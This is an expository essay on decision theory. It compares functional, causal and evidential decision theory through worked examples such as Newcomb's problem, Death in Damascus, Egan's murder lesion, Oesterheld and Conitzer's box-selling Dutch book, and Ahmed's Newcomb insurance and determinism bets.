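FDT recommends taking only one box whether or not the simulation is conscious. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. They think the agent should ask which output of this function would have the best results, counting everything that depends on the output.

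Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate what they call *subjunctive dependence* with two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. If people enter 6288 + 1048 on both, both display 7336. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on the same sum. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colours have no such connection, since buying a green one in Paris would have left the Tokyo one pink. An accurate predictor resembles a second calculator working out the agent's decision. It may use a computer simulation, a mental picture of her or notes on scratch paper.

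In Pearl's notation, CDT values an act by the expected utility given do(act = a), and FDT by the expected utility given do(output = a). FDT therefore intervenes on a different variable:

```
Newcomb's problem:   act ← output → prediction → contents
Smoking lesion:      output → smoking ← lesion → cancer
```

Setting the output to "one box" in the first graph changes the prediction as well as the act. At R = 0.99, taking one box is worth 990,000 and taking both is worth 11,000. In the second graph, no arrow runs from the output to the lesion, so Susan's probability of having the lesion stays at 0.2 whatever the output. Smoking is therefore worth −8.8 and abstaining −18.8, as under CDT. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) places FDT between CDT and EDT in how much of the world an agent should imagine changing along with her act.

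Yudkowsky and Soares call the lesion problem "badly confused" and prefer an example about termites. In their version of the lesion problem, the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking, and therefore which of two functions she is running, but she can't tell which. FDT still recommends smoking. They point out that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation.

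A woman hears a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether this is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. The letter explains all this. If she receives it, paying is a sign that she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. Knowing her own desires doesn't change this, because they aren't the source of the correlation. The letter is a common effect of the infestation and the forecast, like Muggsy's height in the case of the two genes. If she is someone who pays, she gets the letter when she has no termites and loses $1,000 each time, without making termites rarer. CDT and FDT recommend refusing.

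In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) conclude from such cases that EDT takes misleading correlations seriously, while CDT dismisses some correlations that matter. Levinstein and Soares (2020) published an article with the same title in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

FDT also easily handles the three simulations. If the function's output is a probability of taking one box, every copy uses the same probability, so the agent should choose 0.99983. She doesn't have to start from a guess about what her copies will do, so FDT can't lead her to take both boxes because she expects her copies to do so.

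### The theories in mechanised graphs

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, compare the theories within a single framework. They give each variable in a causal graph a second variable, its *mechanism*, which sets how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. Leaving out the mechanism for the winnings, Newcomb's problem becomes:

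```
rule → decision → winnings
rule → prediction mechanism → prediction → winnings
```

The theories calculate different expected winnings from this graph:

EDT: E[winnings | decision]

CDT: E[winnings | do(decision)]

FDT: E[winnings | do(rule)].

EDT treats the decision as evidence about the agent's decision rule, and so about the prediction. CDT intervenes on the decision, cutting the arrow from the rule, so the decision is not evidence about the prediction. FDT intervenes on the rule, which affects the winnings through both the decision and the prediction.

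FDT thus differs from CDT in choosing a rule instead of an act. MacDermott and colleagues identify a further difference in what counts as an effect, which they illustrate with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents running the same program. Each would do better by defecting, whatever the other did, but both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. On a physical reading, changing how the program compiles on one machine leaves the other machine as it was. On a *logical* reading, the change affects what the program does wherever it runs. With these two differences kept apart, there is room for a theory between CDT and FDT:

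| | Chooses | Kind of dependence | Newcomb's problem | Identical programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Act | Evidential | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Act | Physical | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | Rule | Physical | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Rule | Logical | One box | Cooperate |

"Updateless" means the agent chooses a rule without first taking account of what she has observed. This makes no difference in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, where she can't see into the opaque box.

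The third row shows that taking one box and smoking can both be defended without logical dependence. Updateless CDT recommends taking one box because the rule physically influences the prediction, and it recommends smoking because the rule doesn't influence the lesion. But it has the same timing problem as Spohn's account, because the rule has already influenced the prediction by the time the agent faces the boxes. FDT avoids this problem because a mathematical function isn't located in time, and its output is the same whether the predictor or the agent calculates it first.

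FDT's disadvantage is that nobody knows how to discover logical effects, which MacDermott and colleagues call its "epistemic problem". They explain that an agent could learn what EDT needs by observing similar people, and what CDT needs from an experiment that assigned acts at random. For updateless CDT, the experiment would assign rules. Logical effects can't be discovered by experiment, because no experiment can make a mathematical function return a different output.

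### Supposing the impossible

If a function returns "one box" for a certain input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. To evaluate taking both boxes, an FDT agent has to suppose something mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such suppositions.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows how two attempts to provide one fell short. Both concern updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. The first attempt uses a graph of logical connections. Building the graph would require finding every copy of the agent's algorithm in a world made of molecules, including copies in an unfamiliar programming language. The graph would also have to include algorithms that only resemble the agent's or contain a rough model of her.

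The second attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The search goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some choice leads to that outcome, and recommends the first choice for which it finds one. Suppose it advises a program that always chooses Low, worth 1, over Medium, worth 2, and High, worth 3. The search can easily prove that the program doesn't choose Medium. In logic, a conditional with a false first part is true, so the search can also prove "if the program chooses Medium, it gets 3", and may recommend Medium as the best option. Soares and Fallenstein note that this can't happen when the search advises itself, because it would choose any option it had proved it wouldn't choose, which is a contradiction.

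Schwarz raises the same worry in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using the example of mathematicians who suppose that there is a largest prime and accept the contradiction that follows. If FDT's suppositions work like that, then supposing that the function returns "both boxes" would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million and that it contains a round square. Schwarz also asks what should stay the same under such a supposition. If supposing a different output for one problem also changed the outputs for other problems, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

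Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason about conjectures before anyone knows whether they are true, and FDT requires answers only to narrow questions, such as how a particular forecast would change if the procedure had a different output. The comparison works while the agent doesn't know what her procedure will return. But asking what would happen if a claim were true is different from being unsure whether it is true. If she just conditions on each possible output, as in one variant they mention, she may again count misleading correlations, which FDT was meant to avoid.

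Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes in this situation. Such agents could exist, so this supposition isn't impossible. It would also be enough for Newcomb's problem, as long as the predictor responds to what kind of agent she is. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different function. They object that she must also imagine the predictor forecasting as if her actual function behaved like the new one, which brings back the original supposition.

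### From crude statistics to simulation

William MacAskill's main objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is that few predictors run or model the agent's decision procedure. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Or it might paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour, knowing that she will find that box hard to leave behind. Since neither predictor runs or models her decision procedure, FDT would presumably treat the correlation as misleading and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the reason for FDT, because people who favour taking one box don't usually require the predictor to use a simulation.

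An FDT theorist can accept this consequence, because adopting a one-boxing theory earns her nothing extra if the predictor's forecasts don't change as a result. But she must give up the claim to respect a predictor's reliability as such.

MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. If a physical process, such as a lesion, makes people tend to take one box and also leads to a full box, FDT recommends taking both. If an agent examines the lesion, predicts from it that someone will take one box, and fills the box for that reason, FDT presumably recommends taking one. There are also intermediate cases, in which the examiner understands only part of what she is doing or the process gradually becomes more like a person making predictions, and at some point among them a tiny physical change would reverse the advice.

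The objection is much weaker if dependence comes in degrees, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest when they say that an imperfect model weakens the connection without removing it. Let δ be the amount by which changing the output from "both" to "one" would raise the probability of a full box. Taking one box is then better when δ is above the usual threshold of 0.001. At δ = 0.0009, taking both boxes is ahead by $100, and at δ = 0.0011, taking one is ahead by $100. Although the advice changes suddenly at the threshold, the values change smoothly, so the two options are worth nearly the same close to it. The same happens in CDT when the probability an agent assigns to influencing the contents passes one in a thousand. This reply requires a way to measure δ for a crude or half-formed model, which FDT doesn't yet provide.

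MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign wherever ours doesn't, and omits it wherever ours has one. If the sign means "negative" there too, the calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, but if it means "positive", the calculator does exactly what ours does. The physical process doesn't determine which interpretation is right. A defender of FDT could answer that the displays are connected on either interpretation, since one always determines the other, but the defender would still have to say which connections count. On permissive accounts of computation, almost any physical process can be interpreted as running almost any algorithm, and MacAskill points out that part of the American economy might then count as running the agent's.

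### A lesion implanted before birth

The contrast between a predictor and a lesion is harder to maintain if a predictor implants the lesion. Suppose that before Susan was born, a predictor predicted whether she would choose to smoke. If it predicted that she would, it implanted a lesion that causes cancer but has no effect on her choices. The prediction is right with probability 0.9. As before, the risk of cancer is 90% for people with the lesion and 1% for everyone else.

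Susan either has the lesion or lacks it, and smoking still does her no harm, so CDT recommends smoking. If the predictor modelled her decision procedure, FDT counts the lesion as depending on its output. The risk of cancer is then 81.1% if the output is "smoke" and 9.9% if it is "abstain":

Smoke: 10 − 81.1 = −71.1

Abstain: −9.9.

FDT therefore recommends abstaining, but it recommends smoking to someone with a natural lesion and the same health and desires. A critic will say that how Susan got her lesion decades ago can't matter to whether she should smoke today.

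An FDT theorist has to accept the difference, and can say that this case is Newcomb's problem with cancer in place of an empty box. Anyone who would take one box because the predictor modelled her reasoning should abstain from smoking here for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish such cases by asking whether a follower of CDT would bind herself in advance. She would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the predictor examined her. In the ordinary lesion case, she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because this wouldn't improve her health. Susan couldn't have bound herself before birth, but her parents would have had good reason to bind her if they could. The test shows that the two lesions differ, but causal theorists will deny that Susan should now act as if she had made the commitment.

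FDT's advice also depends on details that the medical facts leave open. If the implanted lesion gave people an urge to smoke, a predictor could choose its victims at random and still have a good record, because the lesion would make its forecasts come true. Whether Susan had the lesion would then not depend on her decision procedure, so FDT would recommend smoking.

### Whether followers of FDT do better

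Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the grounds that its followers get more of what they want. Schwarz answers that this depends on what one compares. In one of his examples, a man can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the man will never be in such a situation again. FDT tells him to refuse, because people whose decision procedure returns "refuse" are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz finds this advice insane, since the man is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. Followers of FDT are blackmailed less often, but those who are blackmailed are ruined, while followers of CDT in the same situation lose $1.

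Schwarz admits that he can't refute FDT's verdict from neutral premises, and that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed it. He would rather test a theory on a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider how a theory affects which problems its followers face. They restrict the comparison to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do. Causal theorists can reply that Newcomb's problem is then unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box.

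FDT can do badly even by the broader standard. Schwarz imagines someone deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. The man has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. A reader of Schwarz's blog objected that no line of such fathers could have begun, since the first would have had no reason to have children. Schwarz replied that he meant the connection between the two decisions to be probable, not certain, and that he saw no statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in this case. They live less happily than followers of CDT because they weigh an effect on their own existence that their choice can't have.

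Schwarz thinks that what people care about can explain much of FDT's appeal. A proud man who would rather be ruined than give in has a causal reason to refuse the blackmailer, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. Likewise, a prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own has a causal reason to cooperate. Neither needs a new decision theory. But pride and sympathy give no reason to turn down the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, and Schwarz accepts that agents with these feelings would still take both boxes.

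## When the best act depends on what the agent expects to do

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates taking one, so causal decision theory gives the same advice whatever the agent thinks is in the opaque box. In other problems neither act dominates, and the advice changes with how likely she thinks each prediction is. Those probabilities depend on what she expects to do, which in turn depends on the advice. Sometimes every act looks worse than an alternative once she expects to perform it, which philosophers call *decision instability*.

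### Death in Damascus

The best-known example comes from Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him to expect a visit the next day. He flees to Aleppo and finds Death there, because Death had always planned to meet him in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper then suppose that the man knows how Death works. Death carries an appointment book, written weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. The man will die if he is in the city listed for him in the book, and live otherwise. He must choose between staying in Damascus and going to Aleppo.

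Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the book be right with probability 0.9 whichever city he chooses. If q is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, his credence that the book names Aleppo is

p = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

His choice has no influence on the book, so the causal value of going to Aleppo is 1 − p and that of staying in Damascus is p:

| Credence that he will go to Aleppo | Credence that the book names Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
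|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Whichever city he leans towards, the other looks better. EDT gives both cities a value of 0.1, which leaves him with a tie, but at least those values stay the same as he deliberates.

### Deliberating until the credences settle

Skyrms proposed that the agent should use the results of her calculations to update her beliefs. When an act looks better than what she currently expects to get, she becomes more confident that she will perform it, adjusts her credence about the prediction to match, and calculates again. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) applies this process to the man in Damascus. If he changes his mind in large steps, he may swing back and forth between the cities. If he adjusts continuously, or in steps that shrink in a suitable way, he settles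 at a credence of 0.5 in going to each city. Neither city then looks better, so recalculating doesn't change his credences. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent can keep growing more confident that she will take both boxes, because taking both looks better at every step.

This process is compatible with the belief requirement. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) describes an agent whose credences about what she will do change, while her credence that the predictor foresaw her act, given that she performs it, stays fixed. The man in Damascus can be such an agent. At the settling point, his credence that Death will be waiting in a city, given that he goes there, is still 0.9 for each city. He therefore expects to die with probability 0.9, although each city has a causal value of 0.5. As in Susan's case, the causal value does not measure how well the agent expects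 to fare.

Causal theorists disagree about whether an agent must reach the settling point before she acts. Arntzenius holds that a rational person must be there when she decides. He also identifies her credences about her acts with a *mixed act*, one that selects each option with a certain probability, so the man would perform a mixed act that gives each city a probability of one half. Joyce argues that an agent should use all the free information relevant to her choice before acting, and that her own deliberation keeps providing such information until her credences settle. She may then pick any of the tied acts. Armendt thinks that neither requirement is part of CDT. On his view, the theory endorses whichever act is best by the agent's current beliefs, even if she stops deliberating early because she is tired or has other things to do. He adds that someone who can see that her deliberation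 will end in a tie may as well skip the rest and pick.

The tie is less satisfactory if the cities differ slightly. Reed Richter discussed versions in which travelling is slightly worse than staying, other things being equal. Suppose the journey lowers the value of going to Aleppo by 0.1. The causal values are then equal when p is 0.45, which happens when the man is about 44% confident that he will go to Aleppo. He may then pick either city. Yet he expects Death to find him with probability 0.9 in whichever city he picks, so he expects no better chance of survival if he travels. Under EDT, he should stay at home. A causal theorist will answer that the journey would save his life if the book names Damascus, and that until he decides, he is 55% confident that it does.

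### A lesion that spoils the shooter's aim

Egan built several cases of this kind as counterexamples to CDT. In one, the *murder lesion*, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. She would be very pleased to hit him, but if she missed, he would find out and things would go very badly for her. If she doesn't shoot, life will continue as usual. She is a trained shot, and she thinks she probably won't shoot but would hit him if she did. She also knows that a certain brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and a shaking hand at the critical moment. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most of them miss.

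Shooting does not cause the lesion, so the correlation between them is one that CDT ignores in Susan's case. But Susan's lesion would give her cancer whether or not she smoked, and smoking was better by 10 either way. Mary's lesion determines what shooting would achieve. With ℓ for her credence that she has it, and Egan's utilities of 10 for a hit, −10 for a miss and 0 for not shooting, the causal value of shooting is

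U(shoot) = 10(1 − ℓ) − 10ℓ = 10 − 20ℓ,

if we assume that she misses exactly when she has the lesion. Shooting is better when ℓ is below one half and worse when it is above. Egan gives no frequencies, so suppose that 80% of people who shoot have the lesion and 10% of people who don't:

| Credence that she will shoot | Credence in the lesion | Value of shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 6.6 |
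| 0.57 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Nearly 1 | 0.80 | −6 |

At first Mary is only 10% confident that she will shoot, and the formula recommends shooting. If she decides to shoot, she should expect to miss. Egan concludes that CDT endorses an act Mary confidently expects to cause the worse outcome, and says that he and the people he asked find shooting clearly irrational. EDT also recommends against shooting, because it values shooting at −6.

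Armendt answers that Egan has applied advice based on Mary's initial beliefs to a decision she makes after those beliefs have changed. CDT recommends shooting while she thinks she lacks the lesion and refraining once she thinks she has it. He suspects that Egan's intuition comes from stopping this deliberation after one step for no good reason. If Mary went on to become confident that she would refrain, she would conclude that she probably lacked the lesion, and shooting would look good again, with a value of 8 on the figures above.

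This is a fair answer to the charge that CDT tells Mary to shoot while she expects to miss, but it doesn't make refraining the only rational choice. Her credences settle when she is 57% confident that she will shoot, where the two acts are tied. Joyce lets her pick either, Arntzenius would have her perform a mixture that selects shooting with probability 0.57, and Armendt makes the answer depend on where her deliberation stops. Anyone who is sure she should refrain will find all three answers too permissive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood both object that deliberation should settle on an option rather than on a set of probabilities.

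An act is *ratifiable* if it has the highest expected utility on the supposition that the agent performs it. Taking both boxes is ratifiable, but neither city is ratifiable for the man in Damascus, and neither option is for Mary. One way to break the tie is to compare degrees of ratifiability, which Gallow and David Barnett have proposed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it for two options, an act's degree is its value minus the value of the alternative, with both calculated on the supposition that the agent performs the act. With the figures above, shooting has a degree of −6 and refraining one of −8, so on this proposal Mary should shoot. If 30% of people who don't shoot had the lesion instead of 10%, refraining would have a degree of −4 and she should refrain. It seems odd that what Mary should do depends on how common the lesion is among people who never shoot anyone.

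It is also unclear whether a two-boxer can share Egan's judgement. Egan objects that Mary expects shooting to *cause* the worse outcome, and two-boxers don't expect that of taking both boxes. So it looks possible to take both boxes and still tell Mary not to shoot. Ahmed rejects CDT, but he argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if the theory is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases too. Rhys Borchert and Jack Spencer argued in 2024 that solutions to unstable problems are hard to reconcile with taking both boxes. If they are right, a two-boxer may have to accept the tie.

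### Buying a box that is probably empty

In the cases so far, CDT merely permits more than one act where many people want a firm answer. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe an offer on which a follower of CDT loses money he could have kept. A seller has two boxes priced at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. She can foresee the outcome of any randomising device the buyer has.

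If he buys either box, it has a 25% chance of holding $3. On average he gets back $0.75 for his dollar, so he loses $0.25. Under EDT, he should therefore keep his money.

The causal calculation uses his credences about what is in the boxes before he takes his own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller expected him to buy the first box or the second, and p₀ his credence that she expected him to buy neither. The first box is full unless she expected him to buy it, so the probability that it is full is p₀ + p₂. For the second box it is p₀ + p₁. Together these come to

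2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀,

which is at least 1. At least one of the boxes must therefore be full with a probability of one half or more. That makes it worth $1.50 or more, and CDT recommends paying a dollar for it.

The bound holds for any credences he could have, so he can't escape it by thinking longer. Suppose that when the seller is wrong, she is equally likely to have predicted either of the other two options. The contents are then worth the following amounts to him:

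| What he expects to do | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the first box | $0.75 | $2.63 |
| Buy the second box | $2.63 | $0.75 |
| Buy nothing | $2.63 | $2.63 |
| Buy one of them, each equally likely | $1.69 | $1.69 |

None of the options is ratifiable. If he expects to buy one box, the other looks better, and if he expects to buy nothing, both look worth buying. His credences settle in the last row, where he is certain that he will buy a box and indifferent about which. The causal formula values each purchase at $0.69 after subtracting the price. But he knows that the box he picks will be empty with probability 0.75, so he expects to lose $0.25. His beliefs about the predictor are accurate throughout. Settled credences thus let him meet the belief requirement but don't help him meet the payoff requirement.

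Two-boxers explain their small winnings by saying that they never had a chance at the million. The buyer can't quite say the same, since he could have kept his dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this makes his loss more troubling than the two-boxer's small winnings, and point out that it would give other people a reason to seek him out. He can reply that at least one of the boxes always contains $3, so declining is never the best of his three options, and a friend who had seen inside the boxes would always tell him to buy.

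The friend is less help here than in Newcomb's problem, where she would say "both" whatever she saw, because here she would sometimes name the first box and sometimes the second. The buyer knows that some purchase would be profitable, but he doesn't know which, and the one he chooses will probably lose money. It can be reasonable to choose an option that is certain not to be the best if each of the others may well turn out badly. The causal formula allows for this, but the credences it uses don't take the buyer's own choice into account.

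### Tossing a coin

If the buyer chose between the boxes by flipping a coin that the seller couldn't predict, she would be right about his purchase at most half the time, and he would gain at least $0.50 on average. Such a coin would also help the man in Damascus, raising his chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.5. By the causal formula, choosing each city with probability 0.5 is ratifiable, even though choosing either city with certainty is not.

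But the coin works by making the predictor less accurate. An agent who thinks her final pick is independent of the prediction can't also believe the prediction is right with probability 0.75 or 0.9. The same applies when the buyer picks at the settling point. If his pick is unpredictable, he profits, but the accuracy stated in the problem doesn't hold for him, whereas if it is as predictable as his other choices, he meets the belief requirement and loses money.

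The usual form of CDT doesn't require the buyer to toss a coin. He never strictly prefers tossing to buying the better box, and when the boxes are tied he might always take the first in alphabetical order, which a seller could learn. A seller can also penalise tossing. Paul Weirich imagined a version of Death in Damascus in which Death finds the man wherever he is if he randomises. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, the seller watches the buyer and empties both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing it then causes him to lose about a dollar. CDT therefore rules out tossing it, and he faces the original offer again.

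A causal theorist could instead deny that anyone can predict a careful follower of CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller only has to do slightly better than chance. If she predicts which box he will buy with probability ½ + ε, she makes a profit by replacing the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). For example, at an accuracy of 0.55 she could put in $2.10. Some box would still look worth at least $1.05 to him, and he would get back $0.945 on average. People are usually at least this predictable, even when they would rather not be. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. They also consider a buyer that is a deterministic computer program. A seller who had read its code could predict it perfectly, and it would be strange to conclude that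 such a program can't follow CDT.

### Paying to avoid the offer

So far the buyer loses only on average, and CDT and EDT disagree about which average is the right one. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer will be offered the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if he pays her $0.20. He knows all of this in advance, and on Monday he can't commit himself to what he will do on Tuesday.

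On Monday, a buyer who follows CDT treats Tuesday's purchase like any other future event. He foresees that he will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays $0.20 to prevent it. This guarantees that he loses money, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. A series of deals that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*, and philosophers often treat vulnerability to one as a sign of irrationality. The seller doesn't need to know anything the buyer doesn't, because a third person could make the prediction and fill the boxes.

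On Monday, the buyer disagrees with what he will do on Tuesday. Such disagreements aren't always a fault. Before the predictor examines her, a follower of CDT would pay to commit herself to taking one box, but afterwards she takes both because she can no longer influence whether she gets the million. EDT's advice changes similarly when both boxes are transparent, once the agent sees what they contain. But in the seller's scheme, the prediction is already in place on Monday, and the buyer learns nothing about it overnight. His evaluation changes only because on Tuesday the choice has become his present one. This difference from Newcomb's problem makes the Dutch book hard for a causal theorist to explain away.

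If he could commit himself on Monday, he would avoid the certain loss, because a plan to refuse both offers is $0.20 better than opting out, whatever the boxes contain. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a modified theory on which, as on Meacham's, the agent follows the plan he would have committed to. This removes the Dutch book but not the average loss, because the prediction is already fixed on Monday and a plan to buy the better-looking box still has a higher causal value than a plan to buy nothing. To influence the prediction, he would have to commit before Sunday. Committing to a particular box would then be worth −$0.25 and committing to buy nothing would be worth $0, so CDT would recommend committing to buy nothing.

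A theory that recommends acting on the plan people would have made before the prediction has the same timing problem as earlier proposals about binding. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine someone who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. A predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the theory refers back to her first decision, it recommends taking one box on Saturday, but only because she had a choice about a peppermint before the prediction, and few causal theorists would accept that.

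### Reasoning from the worst case

Oesterheld and Conitzer also mention a modification that keeps CDT's advice about dominant acts. Perhaps the buyer should have a set of credences about the contents of each box, rather than a single one, and value each option by the credence that makes it look worst.

The set could include every way of dividing his confidence among the three options, with a 0.75 probability that the prediction is right whichever he chooses. Buying the first box then has its lowest value, −$0.25, when he is certain to buy it. The second box has the same worst case, and buying nothing is worth $0, so he declines. The rule still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is better by $1,000 under every credence and therefore also in the worst case. Susan smokes for the same reason. For Mary, shooting has a worst-case value of −6, so she refrains, as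 Egan thinks she should.

These are attractive results, and each member of the set is consistent with the predictor's accuracy. But once the buyer realises that he is going to decline, he should be confident that both boxes are full. To keep declining, he must still think he might buy one. Joyce's requirement that an agent use all her free information before acting rules this out. The rule also conflicts with a principle that ordinary expected utility supports. If one of two bets is bound to win, and the prizes are generous enough, an agent with a single set of credences will always want to take at least one of them. The seller makes her money from people who reason that way, but in most situations nobody has arranged the bets in response to a prediction, and turning both down would waste an opportunity.

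### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed designed a further problem to answer the two-boxer's remark to one-boxers, "You could have done better." In *Newcomb insurance*, the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The transparent box is empty. After choosing one box or both, but before looking inside, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. She knows about the bet from the start. Her total winnings are:

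| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Each plan that ends with a bet on "right" is $50 worse, in both columns, than a plan that makes the other choice of boxes and bets on "wrong". A follower of CDT who chose a whole plan at the start would therefore never plan to bet on "right". But if R is 0.8, then once she has chosen her boxes, betting on "right" is worth $5 and betting on "wrong" is worth −$5. CDT and EDT agree about this, since the bet is on a fact she can no longer affect.

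If she foresees how she will bet, she is left with the two plans that end in "right". If p is her credence that the predictor expected one box, taking one box is worth 200p − 75 and taking both is worth 25, so she takes one box if p is above one half. Her initial belief about the prediction therefore settles her choice. Leaning towards an act strengthens the belief that favours it, so the act looks better, the reverse of what happens in Damascus. Someone who starts out thinking that the predictor expected both boxes gets $25, while a follower of EDT takes one box and averages $85. Whatever the follower of CDT does, another plan would have paid her $50 more. Ahmed grants that this is also true of EDT. He concludes that "You could have done better" can't favour CDT, because it applies to followers of both theories.

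Neal replies that nobody could set up this problem by ordinary means. Some participants will choose between whole plans, and for them the two undominated plans behave like the two cities. Taking one box and betting on "wrong" is worth $75, while taking both and betting on "wrong" is worth 200p − 25, which is more only if p is above ½. Neal imagines a participant with a display showing "1" or "2" and a button that switches it. The number showing when a hidden timer runs out is her final choice. Each time she leans towards one option, she has a reason to press the button. Eventually she will be switching back and forth, spending half the time on each number, so her final choice will be effectively random even if she never intended to randomise.

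If that choice is independent of the prediction and she thinks each prediction is equally likely, the prediction is right only half the time. This contradicts the stated accuracy, which must be above 0.75 for her to bet on "right". To predict such a participant, the predictor would have to simulate everything that affects when she presses the button, including her thoughts about dinner. Neal thinks it doesn't help to stipulate that she can't randomise, because reasoning by CDT is a way of randomising here, and it makes no sense to test a theory on a problem where no one is allowed to use it.

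If the predictor does simulate her, she may be the simulation, and Neal recalculates on that basis. Suppose she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant, wants the real participant to get the money, and expects her counterpart to take one box and bet on "right". The same plan is then worth $125 to her, and the other three are worth $100, $50 and −$25. It is ratifiable, and EDT also recommends it. No other plan can be worth more, so nobody could tell her that she should have done better. Neal doubts that a simulation could be accurate enough, since she wavers so much that a tiny error might change her decision.

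This reply works best for participants who choose between whole plans. On the analysis above, a follower of CDT who foresees her own bet doesn't waver, and a predictor might learn from statistics which people start with which hunch. Neal questions whether a thoughtful person would let an initial hunch decide the matter, but that is a weaker claim than saying nobody could predict her. Ahmed's point about "You could have done better" concerns the participant who foresees her own bet.

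Neal wonders whether a similar argument would show that the seller's offer is impossible too. It would have to show much more in that case, because Newcomb insurance needs a predictor who is right more than three quarters of the time at the stated odds, whereas the seller can make money with any accuracy above one half. Wavering between the boxes would protect the buyer only if it left no pattern at all in his final choices. The people who lost to the rock-paper-scissors program were presumably trying to avoid patterns too.

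## When laws fix the act or its outcome is already known

A causal theorist can say that a human predictor, however accurate, would have been wrong if the agent had chosen differently. Deterministic laws of nature rule out this answer. Under such laws, a complete state of the world at one time allows only one future, so the distant past and the laws together settle what the agent does now. Anyone who could work out their consequences could predict her choice perfectly. To suppose that she chooses differently, we have to suppose that the past or the laws were different, although she can influence neither. Ahmed used this fact to construct bets on which causal decision theory seems to recommend a guaranteed loss.

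### A bet on the distant past

In a draft of the argument, *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P. P is true if the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie will now lower her hand. She accepts the first bet by raising her hand and the second by lowering it:

| | P is true | P is false |
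|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower her hand | $1 | −$10 |

Suzie believes determinism is true. She also believes she is free, at least in the sense that a decision theory should be able to advise her. She can therefore work out that P is true if she lowers her hand and false if she raises it. She is certain to lose $1 if she raises it and to win $1 if she lowers it.

Nothing she does now affects what happened in 10 million BC, so the causal formula gives P the same credence, p, for both acts:

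U(raise) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(lower) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

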